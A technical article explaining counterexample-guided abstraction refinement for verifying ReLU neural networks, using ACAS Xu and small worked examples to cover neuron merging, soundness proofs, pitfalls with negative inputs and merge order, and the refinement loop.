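# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for neural network verification: the loop and its parameters

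## Verifying a neural network by checking a smaller one

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for proving that a system always meets a requirement by checking a simplified version of the system. For a neural network, the simplified version is a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If no permitted input pushes the smaller network's output over a limit, then none pushes the original's over it either, which completes the proof. If some input does, the original may still stay within the limit, because the smaller network's output can be higher. A program then runs that input through the original network to check. If the original stays within the limit, the program makes the smaller network slightly larger, so that it matches the original more closely, and tries again.

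The usual test case in this field is ACAS Xu, the version of an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes it in most detail. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised doubts about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs (the other aircraft's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and returns a score for each possible piece of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

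Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Verification is meant to rule out wrong answers at inputs between the tested ones, which no number of simulations can do. The 45 networks are an early prototype, so proofs about them apply to a benchmark, not to equipment in service.

### Networks and queries

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a feedforward network in which each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to get a sum s, and outputs ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Values flow from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer, which computes weighted sums but does not apply the ReLU. Real networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each sum, but the examples here set it to zero.

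Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, give a network small enough to evaluate by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The weights from x to the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights from the hidden neurons to y are 1 and 2. The network computes y = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x), whose graph is a V with a steeper left arm. For x = 3, the hidden neurons have weighted sums 3 and −3, so they output 3 and 0, and y = 1·3 + 2·0 = 3. For x = −2, they output 0 and 2, and y = 4.

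A verification query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ consists of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The verifier checks whether P(x₀) and Q(N(x₀)) both hold for some input x₀. Q is the negation of the desired property, so such an input violates the property. If one exists, the verifier answers SAT (satisfiable) and returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the property holds.

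Suppose the output of the V-shaped network should never exceed 3 while x lies between −1 and 3. Then P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and Q is y > 3. The output is at most 2 on the left arm and 3 on the right, so the answer is UNSAT. If P allows x down to −2, the answer becomes SAT, and x = −2 is a counterexample because its output is 4.

Elboher and colleagues consider only queries with linear constraints on the input, a single output, and an output condition y > c for some constant c. Some ACAS Xu properties nearly have this form already. One requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Negating it gives the output condition that the score is above that threshold.

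Robustness takes one more step. Katz and colleagues count a network as δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x₀ by at most δ in each coordinate. Suppose advice i has the lowest score at x₀, and advice j is a rival. The rival overtakes when its score drops below the other, that is, when yᵢ − yⱼ > 0. So one gives the network a new single output z = yᵢ − yⱼ, which is again a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. P confines each input coordinate to within δ of its value in x₀, and Q becomes z > 0. If the two scores at x₀ are, say, 2 and 7, then z starts at −5, and the query amounts to whether any nearby input can lift it past zero. (A tie, z = 0, slips through this strict version. Elboher and colleagues count ties as violations when they state the property.)

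That covers one of the four rivals. To cover all four at once, one can add a neuron tⱼ = max(0, yᵢ − yⱼ) for each rival and make the sum of these neurons the output. The sum is positive exactly when at least one rival has overtaken. Elboher and colleagues use this method for any conditions joined by "or", and the number of extra neurons is usually negligible compared with the size of the network.

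### Why size matters

These queries are hard because the ReLU has a kink. Each hidden neuron is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it outputs 0). Once we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula and the query becomes a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve. For the V-shaped network with −1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y > 3, if only the first neuron is active, then y = x, and x > 3 contradicts x ≤ 3. If only the second is active, then y = −2x, and −2x > 3 contradicts x ≥ −1. The two remaining combinations are possible only at x = 0, where the output is 0.

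Each neuron can be active or inactive, so n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and no verifier checks them all. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after several repairs. It also derives bounds that settle many neurons without a split. Even so, checking one ACAS Xu property took Reluplex roughly 394,500 seconds of computing over 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

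There is a theoretical reason to expect this kind of trouble. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, find gaps in both halves of the proof. One half guesses a violating input and checks it, but does not show that such an input can be written down in reasonable length. The other half encodes true and false as numbers near 1 and near 0, and this encoding does not work as given. They repair both halves, so the result holds. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so using shallow networks does not avoid the difficulty.

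They also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, because the number of active/inactive combinations to try is then bounded. This is a reason to use abstraction to reduce the number of neurons. The result concerns the worst case, though, so the smaller of two networks isn't guaranteed to be faster to verify on a particular query.

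A verifier is sound if its answers are correct, so that UNSAT means no violating input exists and SAT means one does. It is complete if it can always reach one of these two answers; an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex, as a set of mathematical rules, is both sound and complete. Their implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed and included checks on the rounding error, but they acknowledge that these checks increase confidence without guaranteeing soundness. CEGAR repeatedly calls such a tool as its underlying verifier and inherits its weaknesses. For example, if the verifier is incomplete, the whole loop can be too.

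### What an answer about the smaller network is worth

Let N be the original network and N̄ the smaller, abstract network. N̄ is an over-approximation of N if N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed input x. Suppose the verifier returns UNSAT for ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩, where Q is "output greater than c". Then N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c for every input x that meets P, so the property also holds for the original network, and there is no need to run the verifier on it.

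SAT carries no such weight. Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with an input x₀ for which the original outputs 3 and the abstract network outputs 5. Whether the gap of 2 does any harm depends on the limit:

| Property to prove | Abstract network at x₀ | Original at x₀ | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output never above 10 | 5, within the limit | 3, within the limit | x₀ raises no alarm; if the verifier returns UNSAT for N̄, the property holds for N |
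| Output never above 4 | 5, over the limit | 3, within the limit | the verifier may return SAT with x₀, a false alarm |

In the second row, x₀ is a spurious counterexample because it violates the property in the abstract network but not in the original. Checking this takes a single pass through the original network. The check doesn't prove the property, since some other input might still take the original above 4. If the original had returned 4.5 at x₀, the counterexample would have been real and the search would have ended with SAT.

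After a spurious counterexample, the verifier refines the abstract network, bringing its output closer to the original's without letting it fall below. If the refined network outputs 3.5 at x₀, that input no longer exceeds the limit of 4, and the verifier can try again. Soundness requires only that the abstract network's output is never lower than the original's, while the size of the gap affects how many spurious counterexamples the verifier has to work through. An approximation that was closer on average but sometimes fell below the original would be useless here, because an upper bound on its output would not guarantee the same bound for N.

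### From model checking to merged neurons

Researchers in model checking, the automatic analysis of all states a program or circuit can reach, knew of this asymmetry long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The number of states explodes as designs grow, so engineers group states and analyse the groups. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the cycle of grouping, checking and regrouping in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They credit Robert Kurshan's earlier "localization reduction" with a first use of counterexamples for this purpose.

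Their smallest example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The requirement is that it always eventually turns red again. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", then "go" can follow "go", because yellow follows green in the original. The abstract light can therefore stay in "go" forever, which violates the requirement, but the real light cannot. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes this false counterexample.

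With three colours there is only one sensible split, but in general there are many. The best one removes the counterexample and keeps the abstract model as small as possible. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard, so they used a fast rule that gives a good split instead. After three refinements, the method found a subtle error in a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which their ordinary model checkers could not handle.

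Pulina and Tacchella applied the idea to neural networks in 2010, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas later work uses the ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella kept every neuron and simplified the curve by covering it with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's steepest slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across a box, and narrower boxes fit it more tightly. The resulting abstract network returns an interval that is certain to contain the true output. If the interval always stays within the safety limits, so does the output.

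They tried this on a network with three hidden neurons that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's position from its six joint angles. The safe zone ran from −0.35 m to 0.35 m, but the tightest range they could prove for the original network was −0.575 m to 0.575 m, which took 11 rounds. Starting with too much precision made the solver much slower. For the easier range of ±0.65 m, it reached the same answer in 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. This is a good reason to start with a coarse abstraction, at least with their encoding.

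In Pulina and Tacchella's loop, the only effect of a spurious counterexample is to shrink p by the same fixed factor for every neuron, regardless of where in the network the exaggeration arose. They note this and call their method counterexample-triggered rather than counterexample-guided.

Elboher and colleagues (CAV 2020) leave the ReLU exact and reduce the number of neurons. Each abstract neuron replaces a group of original ones, with weights chosen so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. The result is still a ReLU network, so any verifier for such networks can check it; they used Marabou (2019). Because each abstract neuron corresponds to particular original neurons, a spurious counterexample can guide the refinement. Running it through both networks shows where their values diverge.

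The procedure does not specify how to build the first abstract network or how to refine it, since soundness does not depend on either. The user must decide which neurons are similar enough to group, and the closeness measure is the number that expresses this similarity. The user must also choose a culprit strategy, the rule that picks which neuron to split from its group after each spurious counterexample.

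## Building the fully merged network

Merging two neurons replaces their values with a single new one, which is safe only if one knows whether a higher value raises or lowers the network's output. If it always raises the output, the abstract neuron's value may exceed those of the neurons it replaces, but if it lowers the output, the abstract neuron's value must not exceed theirs. Many neurons have no consistent effect, because they influence the output along several paths, some raising it and others lowering it. Elboher and colleagues therefore first rewrite the network so that each hidden neuron affects the output in only one direction.

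### Four categories of neuron

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, give the example of a neuron v that feeds three neurons a, b and c in the next layer with weights 2, 4 and −1. These feed the output with weights 2, −1 and 3. Suppose v rises by 1. If a, b and c are all active, a rises by 2, b rises by 4 and c falls by 1, so the output changes by 2·2 − 1·4 − 3·1 = −3. If only a is active, the output rises by 4 instead. Whether increasing v raises or lowers the output depends on the input, so neither overstating nor understating v is always safe.

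The remedy is to copy v and divide its outgoing edges among the copies. Elboher and colleagues do this in two steps. They first replace each hidden neuron with a *pos* copy, which keeps only the positive outgoing weights, and a *neg* copy, which keeps only the negative ones. Both copies keep all the incoming weights, so they have the same value as the original neuron.

The next step works backwards from the output and sorts neurons by their effect on it. A neuron is *inc* if raising its value raises the output, and *dec* if lowering its value raises the output. The output neuron is inc. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, the procedure splits each neuron in the layer before it into a copy that feeds only inc neurons and a copy that feeds only dec neurons. A pos copy that feeds inc neurons is also inc. Raising it raises those neurons or leaves them unchanged, since the ReLU never falls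 as its input grows, so the output also rises or stays the same. A neg copy that feeds dec neurons is inc as well, because raising it lowers those neurons or leaves them unchanged, which has the same effect on the output.

In the example, a and c are inc and b is dec. So v turns into three neurons: a pos-inc copy with weight 2 to a, a pos-dec copy with weight 4 to b, and a neg-dec copy with weight −1 to c. No negative weight leads from v to a dec neuron, so v needs no neg-inc copy. The four categories, with the rule for merging that the next part explains, are:

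| Category | Outgoing weights | Neurons it feeds | Incoming weights after a merge | Outgoing weights after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pos-inc | positive | inc | maximum | sum |
| neg-inc | negative | dec | maximum | sum |
| pos-dec | positive | dec | minimum | sum |
| neg-dec | negative | inc | minimum | sum |

(The formal definition of inc in Elboher and colleagues requires the output to rise strictly. A ReLU network cannot promise that, since a change disappears whenever the next neuron is inactive. The construction guarantees that the output does not fall, and the proof below needs no more than that. In the same way, "positive" and "negative" weights include zero, which stands for a missing edge.)

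The prepared network computes exactly the same function as the original. Each copy of a neuron in the next layer keeps all the incoming weights of its original, and each of those weights now comes from exactly one copy of the neuron that used to supply it. That copy has the same value as its original, so the weighted sum is unchanged. The same argument applies to each layer up to the output.

Each hidden neuron has at most four copies, so the number of hidden neurons grows at most fourfold. This factor does not compound from layer to layer, because copying the neurons in one layer gives the layer before it more edges to sort but still only four categories. Elboher and colleagues put the prepared version of an ACAS Xu network at 1,200 hidden neurons, up from 300. The true maximum is slightly lower, at 1,100, because neurons in the last hidden layer feed only the output. The output is inc,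 so these neurons can only be pos-inc or neg-dec, and the layer's 50 neurons become at most 100.

The prepared network would normally be harder to verify than the original. Preparation helps only if merging then removes far more neurons than copying added.

### The merging rule and why it is safe

The rule merges two neurons only if they belong to the same hidden layer and category. The abstract neuron's incoming weight from each neuron in the preceding layer is the larger of the two original weights for an inc pair and the smaller for a dec pair. Its outgoing weight to each neuron in the next layer is the sum of the two original weights.

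*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with one input and two pos-inc neurons, which have incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. The abstract neuron has incoming weight max(10, 1) = 10 and outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7. For an input of 20, the original network outputs 3·200 + 4·20 = 680 and the merged network outputs 7·200 = 1,400.

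The restriction to one category is essential. In y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for example, the first neuron is pos-inc and the second is neg-dec. Merging them by taking the maximum of their incoming weights and the sum of their outgoing weights would give an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the output would always be 0. At x = 1 the original network outputs 1, so the merged network would fall below it.

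Elboher and colleagues state as a lemma that a permitted merge never lowers the output, but omit the proof for lack of space. The proof for the pos-inc case takes four steps. Let v and w be the two neurons being merged, and let t be the abstract neuron that replaces them. Let uₚ be the value of neuron p in the preceding layer, and let aₚ and bₚ be the weights from p to v and w, respectively. For any neuron q in the next layer, let c and d be the weights from v and w to q, respectively. Assume that every uₚ is at least 0.

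1. The weighted sum of t adds up the terms max(aₚ, bₚ)·uₚ. Since uₚ is not negative, each term is at least aₚ·uₚ and at least bₚ·uₚ. So the sum for t is at least the sum for v and at least the sum for w.
2. The ReLU preserves order, so t ≥ v and t ≥ w after the ReLU as well.
3. In the original network, v and w together contribute c·v + d·w to the sum of q. In the merged network, t contributes (c + d)·t = c·t + d·t. Because c and d are not negative, this is at least as much.
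4. Every neuron q that t feeds is inc. These neurons rise or stay the same and the rest of their layer does not change, so the output rises or stays the same.

The same argument applies to biases, because a bias acts like the weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1. The abstract neuron therefore takes the larger bias for an inc pair and the smaller bias for a dec pair.

The other three categories differ only in the signs. For neg-inc neurons, t is again at least as high as v and w, but its outgoing weights are negative, so it lowers dec neurons and thereby raises the output. For dec neurons, the minimum makes t at most as high as v and w. A pos-dec neuron then adds less to other dec neurons, and a neg-dec neuron subtracts less from inc neurons. Suppose two neg-dec neurons have incoming weights 3 and 1 from the same input and outgoing weights −1 and −2. At x = 1 they contribute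 −3 − 2 = −5 to the output. The abstract neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight −3, so it contributes −3, which is higher, as required. Using the maximum incoming weight instead would give −9, which is lower than −5.

The same rule can be applied again after a merge. The sum of two positive weights is positive, so t is in the same category as the neurons it replaced. Merging neurons in the next layer doesn't change t's category, since the larger or smaller of two positive weights is also positive. Each further merge therefore produces a network whose output is at least that of the one before, so the final network over-approximates the original.

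When no permitted merge remains, each hidden layer has at most one neuron per category. This is the fully merged network, and Elboher and colleagues call the process abstraction to saturation. They also consider stopping earlier, using sample inputs to judge when the network has become too coarse. For ACAS Xu, the fully merged network has at most 24 hidden neurons, four in each of six layers, or 22 counting only the two categories that can occur in the last layer. A network of 300 hidden neurons therefore grows to as many as 1,100 and then shrinks to 24 or fewer.

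### The running example

The next network has two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and a single hidden layer of three neurons:

| Neuron | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| v₂ | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| v₃ | 2 | −3 | 4 |

Written out, it computes

y = 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

It adapts an example by Elboher and colleagues in which the outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8; 5 and 3 are one way to split that sum. All three neurons have positive weights to the output, so they are all pos-inc and the preparation doesn't change the network.

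Merging v₁ and v₂ gives an abstract neuron with incoming weights max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1 and outgoing weight 5 + 3 = 8. Merging this neuron with v₃ leaves the incoming weights at 4 and −1, because v₃ has 2 and −3, and raises the outgoing weight to 12. The fully merged network is

ȳ = 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Values of v₁, v₂, v₃ | Original output | After merging v₁ and v₂ | Fully merged |
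|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 4, 2 | 25 | 40 | 48 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 3, 0 | 9 | 24 | 36 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 0), merging raises the output by 23, from 25 to 48. The abstract neuron has the same incoming weights as v₂, so it also outputs 4, and v₂'s contribution is unchanged. Merging replaces v₁'s output of 1 with 4, which adds 5·3 = 15, and v₃'s output of 2 with 4, which adds 4·2 = 8.

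In this case, one neuron has the largest weight from both inputs. When the largest weights come from different neurons, the abstract neuron's value can exceed that of every neuron in its group. For example, merging only v₁ and v₃ gives an abstract neuron with incoming weights 2 and −2 and outgoing weight 9. At (1, 0.8), v₁ has the sum −0.6 and v₃ has the sum −0.4, so neither is active and they contribute nothing. The abstract neuron has the sum 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so it is active and contributes 3.6.

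The outputs of all three neurons increase with x₁ and decrease with x₂, so both networks reach their maximum output at (1, 0), which is 25 for the original and 48 for the fully merged network. A single abstract neuron is therefore enough to prove any upper limit of 48 or more. For a limit of at least 25 but below 48, the original network satisfies the property but the fully merged network violates it, so the verifier returns a spurious counterexample.

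The exaggeration can be large enough to make the fully merged network useless for a given property. In the example by Cohen and colleagues, suppose the input lies between 20 and 21 and the output limit is 800. The original network's output is at most 714, so the property holds. The merged network's output is at least 1,400, so every permitted input is a spurious counterexample.

### Inputs below zero

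The proof assumed that the values entering the merged neurons are nonnegative. This is always true between hidden layers, but the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which can be negative.

For example, a network might have one input x and two pos-inc neurons with incoming weights −4 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. At x = −1, it outputs ReLU(4) + ReLU(1) = 5. The rule gives the merged neuron an incoming weight of max(−4, −1) = −1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the merged network outputs 2·ReLU(1) = 2. This is less than 5, so the merged network is not an over-approximation. The larger weight is the wrong choice here because x is negative, so the larger weight gives the smaller product, (−1)·(−1) = 1 instead of (−4)·(−1) = 4.

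The V-shaped network from the introduction has the same problem. It computes max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x), and both of its hidden neurons are pos-inc. Merging them gives 3·max(0, x), which is 0 for every negative x. The original network violates the property that the output is at most 1 for x between −1 and 0, since it outputs 2 at x = −1. But a verifier would return UNSAT when checking this property on the merged network, and the loop would wrongly report the property as proved.

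Only UNSAT answers are at risk, since the loop checks every counterexample on the original network.

Shifting the inputs removes the problem. If the condition P guarantees x ≥ l, the new input x′ = x − l is never negative. A neuron that computed w·x + b now computes w·x′ + (b + w·l), so the shift only changes its bias. In the case with weights −4 and −1, let l = −1. The two neurons become ReLU(−4x′ + 4) and ReLU(−x′ + 1), and merging them gives 2·ReLU(−x′ + 4). At x = −1, x′ is 0 and the merged network outputs 8, which is above the original's 5. But the shift loosens the bound at x = 0, where the original outputs 0 and the merged network outputs 6, because the abstract neuron combines the larger weight of one neuron with the larger bias of the other. Leaving the first hidden layer unmerged would also be sound, but the abstract network would be bigger.

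Elboher and colleagues mention this condition beside their three-neuron example, where they justify the inequality by noting that x₁ and x₂ are ReLU outputs, but their general lemma claims the result for every input and every hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues also claim it for every input. The claim holds in their example, because both incoming weights are positive and a negative input makes both networks output 0, but it fails in general, as the cases above show. Liu and colleagues state their merging lemma, which includes biases, for each input, with no condition on the input's sign.

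Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) state the non-negativity assumption most clearly, in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*. They prove a related fact about merged neurons, that if an abstract inc neuron has a negative sum, so does at least one of the two neurons it replaced. In the proof, they state that the incoming values are ReLU outputs and therefore not negative, and their worked example keeps its inputs between 0 and 1. However, the theorem that relies on this result allows any lower and upper bounds on the inputs.

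None of the four papers includes a shift in its merging rule. This matters for ACAS Xu, whose inputs include angles and are normalised before they reach the networks, so negative values are likely. The published results may still be correct, because a program can shift the inputs when it loads a network, or avoid merging where the condition fails, without the paper mentioning it. But anyone who implements the rule as written should add the condition.

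Merging can also avoid choosing between the two weights by giving each edge of the abstract neuron a range of possible weights. Prabhakar and colleagues used this approach, and *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) builds on their work. The network's output is then the set of all results that weights within these ranges can produce. For ReLU networks, this set contains the original network's output for any input, including negative ones. However, a network with weight ranges is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, so a verifier such as Marabou cannot take it directly as input.

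Negative values also cause a problem there, one layer later. Sotoudeh and Thakur replace the ReLU with a "leaky" version that halves negative sums instead of setting them to 0. Their example has one input, which feeds two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1. At x = 1 these neurons output 1 and −0.5, and two of the network's three outputs repeat those values. After merging, all three outputs depend on a single hidden neuron through nonnegative weights. No choice of these weights can make one output positive and another negative, so the abstraction does not include the true result. The ordinary ReLU would avoid this problem because the two values would be 1 and 0.

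### The order of merging

Elboher and colleagues write that the weights of the abstract network depend only on the groups, not on the order of the merges. Within one layer this is correct, because neither a maximum nor a sum depends on the order of its terms. In the running example, merging v₂ with v₃ and then merging in v₁ also gives 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

The paper's formula for a group's incoming weight is not correct across two adjacent layers, because it covers only the case where the preceding neuron has not been merged. If both layers contain groups, the weights between them are combined by a sum (because the sources merge) and a maximum (because the destinations merge), and the result depends on which is applied first.

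Take two source neurons s₁ and s₂ and two destination neurons d₁ and d₂ in the next layer, all pos-inc. The weights from s₁ to d₁ and from s₂ to d₂ are 1, and the other two weights are 0.

- If the sources merge first, the abstract source has weight 1 + 0 = 1 to d₁ and 0 + 1 = 1 to d₂. Merging the destinations then gives max(1, 1) = 1.
- If the destinations merge first, the abstract destination has weight max(1, 0) = 1 from s₁ and max(0, 1) = 1 from s₂. Merging the sources then gives 1 + 1 = 2.

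Suppose both sources compute ReLU(x) and the output is d₁ + d₂. At x = 1, the original network outputs 2, and so does the network built by merging the sources first. Merging the destinations first gives a network that outputs 4, even though both orders merge the same groups.

Both results are sound because every merge is sound, but one is looser than it needs to be. A maximum of sums is never greater than the corresponding sum of maxima, and a minimum of sums is never smaller than the sum of minima. Merging layer by layer from the input towards the output therefore always gives weights at least as tight as any other order with the same groups. Merging in the opposite direction gives a higher output and possibly extra false alarms.

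Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the order of merges can change the abstract network. In their example, two pairs of inc neurons sit in adjacent layers, and merging the pairs in different orders produces two different networks. The order also matters when merges are undone, because splitting a group can break the over-approximation unless the split respects the order in which the groups formed. Liu and colleagues therefore record which merges depend on which others. In their 2022 work, Elboher and colleagues undo merges in exactly the reverse order. In either case, the program has to fix or store the merge order, because a list of groups does not fully describe an abstract network.

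### Two categories instead of four, and removing neurons outright

Liu and colleagues simplify the preparation by sorting neurons only into inc and dec. The inc copy of a neuron keeps its positive weights to inc neurons and its negative weights to dec neurons, and the dec copy keeps the rest. In their example, neuron v has weights 2, 4 and −1 to a, b and c. It becomes two neurons instead of three, an inc copy with weight 2 to a and a dec copy with weights 4 to b and −1 to c. The network at most doubles in size, so an ACAS Xu network would grow from 300 to at most 600 hidden neurons.

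The distinction between pos and neg is unnecessary for soundness. Overstating an inc neuron's value raises inc neurons through its positive weights and lowers dec neurons through its negative ones, and both effects raise the output. The pos-inc and neg-inc copies of a neuron also have identical incoming weights, as do the two dec copies, so merging either pair changes no value in the network. Splitting neurons into four categories therefore creates up to twice as many neurons as necessary.

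With two categories, merging everything the rule allows would leave at most two neurons per hidden layer, or 12 in total for ACAS Xu. That network is smaller than the one with 24 neurons but also coarser, because its groups are larger. Liu and colleagues stop merging earlier, once a sample input violates the property in the abstract network, a test they take from Elboher and colleagues.

Their other change removes a neuron without merging it. An operation they call Freeze first replaces the neuron with a constant, which is an upper bound on its value if the neuron is inc and a lower bound if it is dec. Like a merge, this never lowers the output. A second operation, Propagate, then multiplies the constant by each outgoing weight, adds the results to the biases in the next layer and deletes the neuron, which leaves the output unchanged.

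Liu and colleagues compare the two operations on a network with three inc neurons:

| Neuron | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Bias | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| v₂ | 4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| v₃ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the neurons output 1, 3 and 0, and the network outputs 2·1 + 3 + 0 = 5. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives incoming weights 4 and −1, bias 2 and outgoing weight 3, which raises the output to 3·5 = 15. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, v₁ lies between 0 and 2, and freezing it at 2 instead gives 2·2 + 3 + 0 = 7. Both operations remove one neuron, but merging overestimates the output by 10 and freezing by 2.

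Freezing gives a tighter bound than full merging on the running example. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the upper bounds of its three neurons are 1, 4 and 2. Freezing all three leaves no hidden neurons and a constant output of 5·1 + 3·4 + 4·2 = 25, which is the highest value the original network can reach. Full merging could only prove a limit of 48. The frozen bound is exact because all three neurons peak at the same input, (1, 0). In the V-shaped network, with x between −1 and 3, the two neurons peak at different inputs, one reaching 3 at x = 3 and the other reaching 1 at x = −1. Freezing both therefore gives 3 + 2·1 = 5, although the true maximum is 3.

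Freezing suits neurons whose values vary little over the permitted inputs, because a frozen neuron no longer responds to the input. A merged neuron still does, and merging suits neurons with similar weights. Liu and colleagues estimate the loss from each operation and choose the one with the smaller loss. Freezing also works with negative inputs, provided that the bounds are correct. But the bounds hold only for inputs that meet P, so a new property with a wider input range requires new bounds. The merging rule doesn't use P as long as the inputs are non-negative.

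Every merge or freeze can change the range of the neurons in later layers, but recomputing the bounds after each step would be slow. Liu and colleagues compute them once, on the original network, with ReluVal, a tool that tracks ranges of values through a network. After some merging, a neuron may well exceed its old bound, so freezing it at that bound can lower the output compared with the network one step earlier. The final network is still an over-approximation of the original, which Liu and colleagues prove by rearranging the steps so that all the freezing comes first, starting from the layer nearest the output, and showing that this order produces the same network. The old bounds are valid in that order because changing a layer never affects the values in the layers before it.

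## The refinement loop, step by step

The fully merged network proves a property only if its output stays within the limit. When its output exceeds the limit at some input, the loop of Elboher and colleagues restores neurons gradually. For a query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ in which Q is "output greater than c", it works as follows:

1. Prepare N so that every hidden neuron has a category, then merge neurons to build the first abstract network N̄.
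2. Run the underlying verifier on ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, stop and report UNSAT. The property holds for N.
4. If the answer is SAT, take the counterexample x₀ and compute N(x₀). If N(x₀) > c, stop and report SAT with x₀.
5. Otherwise x₀ is spurious. Split a group of merged neurons in two and return to step 2 with the new network.

Almost all the computing time goes into step 2. Step 4 runs the original network once, and step 5 compares and adds some weights. All the merging happens in step 1, and from then on the loop only splits.

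### Splitting a group

The program keeps all the weights of the prepared network and a partition that assigns each hidden neuron to exactly one group, so merging loses no information. A split refines the partition by dividing one group into two and leaving the others unchanged. The program then computes the weights of the two new abstract neurons with the same rule as before.

In the running example, the fully merged network has one group, {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Splitting off v₁ gives {v₁} and {v₂, v₃}. Splitting {v₂, v₃} then restores the original network, with one neuron per group.

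There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split a group of m neurons in two. That is 3 for the running example, but about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for a group of 50, the size one category can reach in an ACAS Xu layer. Elboher and colleagues only consider splits that separate a single neuron from its group, which leaves at most m choices. They list splitting groups more evenly as future work.

A split should lower the abstract network's output towards the original's, but not below it. Suppose a pos-inc group G has the abstract neuron t, and a split divides G into G₁ and G₂ with abstract neurons t₁ and t₂. Assume for now that the neighbouring layers contain no merged neurons and that the incoming values are non-negative.

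- Each incoming weight of t is the largest among the members of G. The largest among the members of G₁ or of G₂ cannot exceed it, so t₁ ≤ t and t₂ ≤ t.
- Let c₁ and c₂ be the outgoing weights of t₁ and t₂ to some neuron in the next layer. They are sums over G₁ and G₂, so together they equal the outgoing weight of t. The two new neurons contribute c₁·t₁ + c₂·t₂, which is at most (c₁ + c₂)·t, the contribution of t before the split. The output therefore falls or stays the same.
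- The new network is itself the result of permitted merges, one for each group with more than one member. Its output is therefore never below the original's.

The network after the split, N̄′, satisfies N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed input x. The other three categories work the same way, with minimums or negative outgoing weights where the merging rule has them.

### Three rounds on the running example

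Suppose the output y must never exceed 31 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, so Q is y > 31. The culprit strategy of Elboher and colleagues picks v₁ for the first split.

| Round | Groups | Abstract network | Output at (1, 0) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 | SAT, spurious |
| 2 | {v₁}, {v₂, v₃} | 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 33 | SAT, spurious |
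| 3 | {v₁}, {v₂}, {v₃} | the original network | 25 | UNSAT |

In round 1 the verifier returns (1, 0), a false alarm because the original network outputs only 25 there. Splitting off v₁ restores its own weights, so it outputs 1 instead of 4. The group {v₂, v₃} has incoming weights max(4, 2) = 4 and max(−1, −3) = −1 and outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7. The output at (1, 0) is then 5·1 + 7·4 = 33, which is closer to 25 but still above 31, so the same input causes a second false alarm. Splitting off v₃ restores the original network, whose highest output is 25, so the verifier returns UNSAT.

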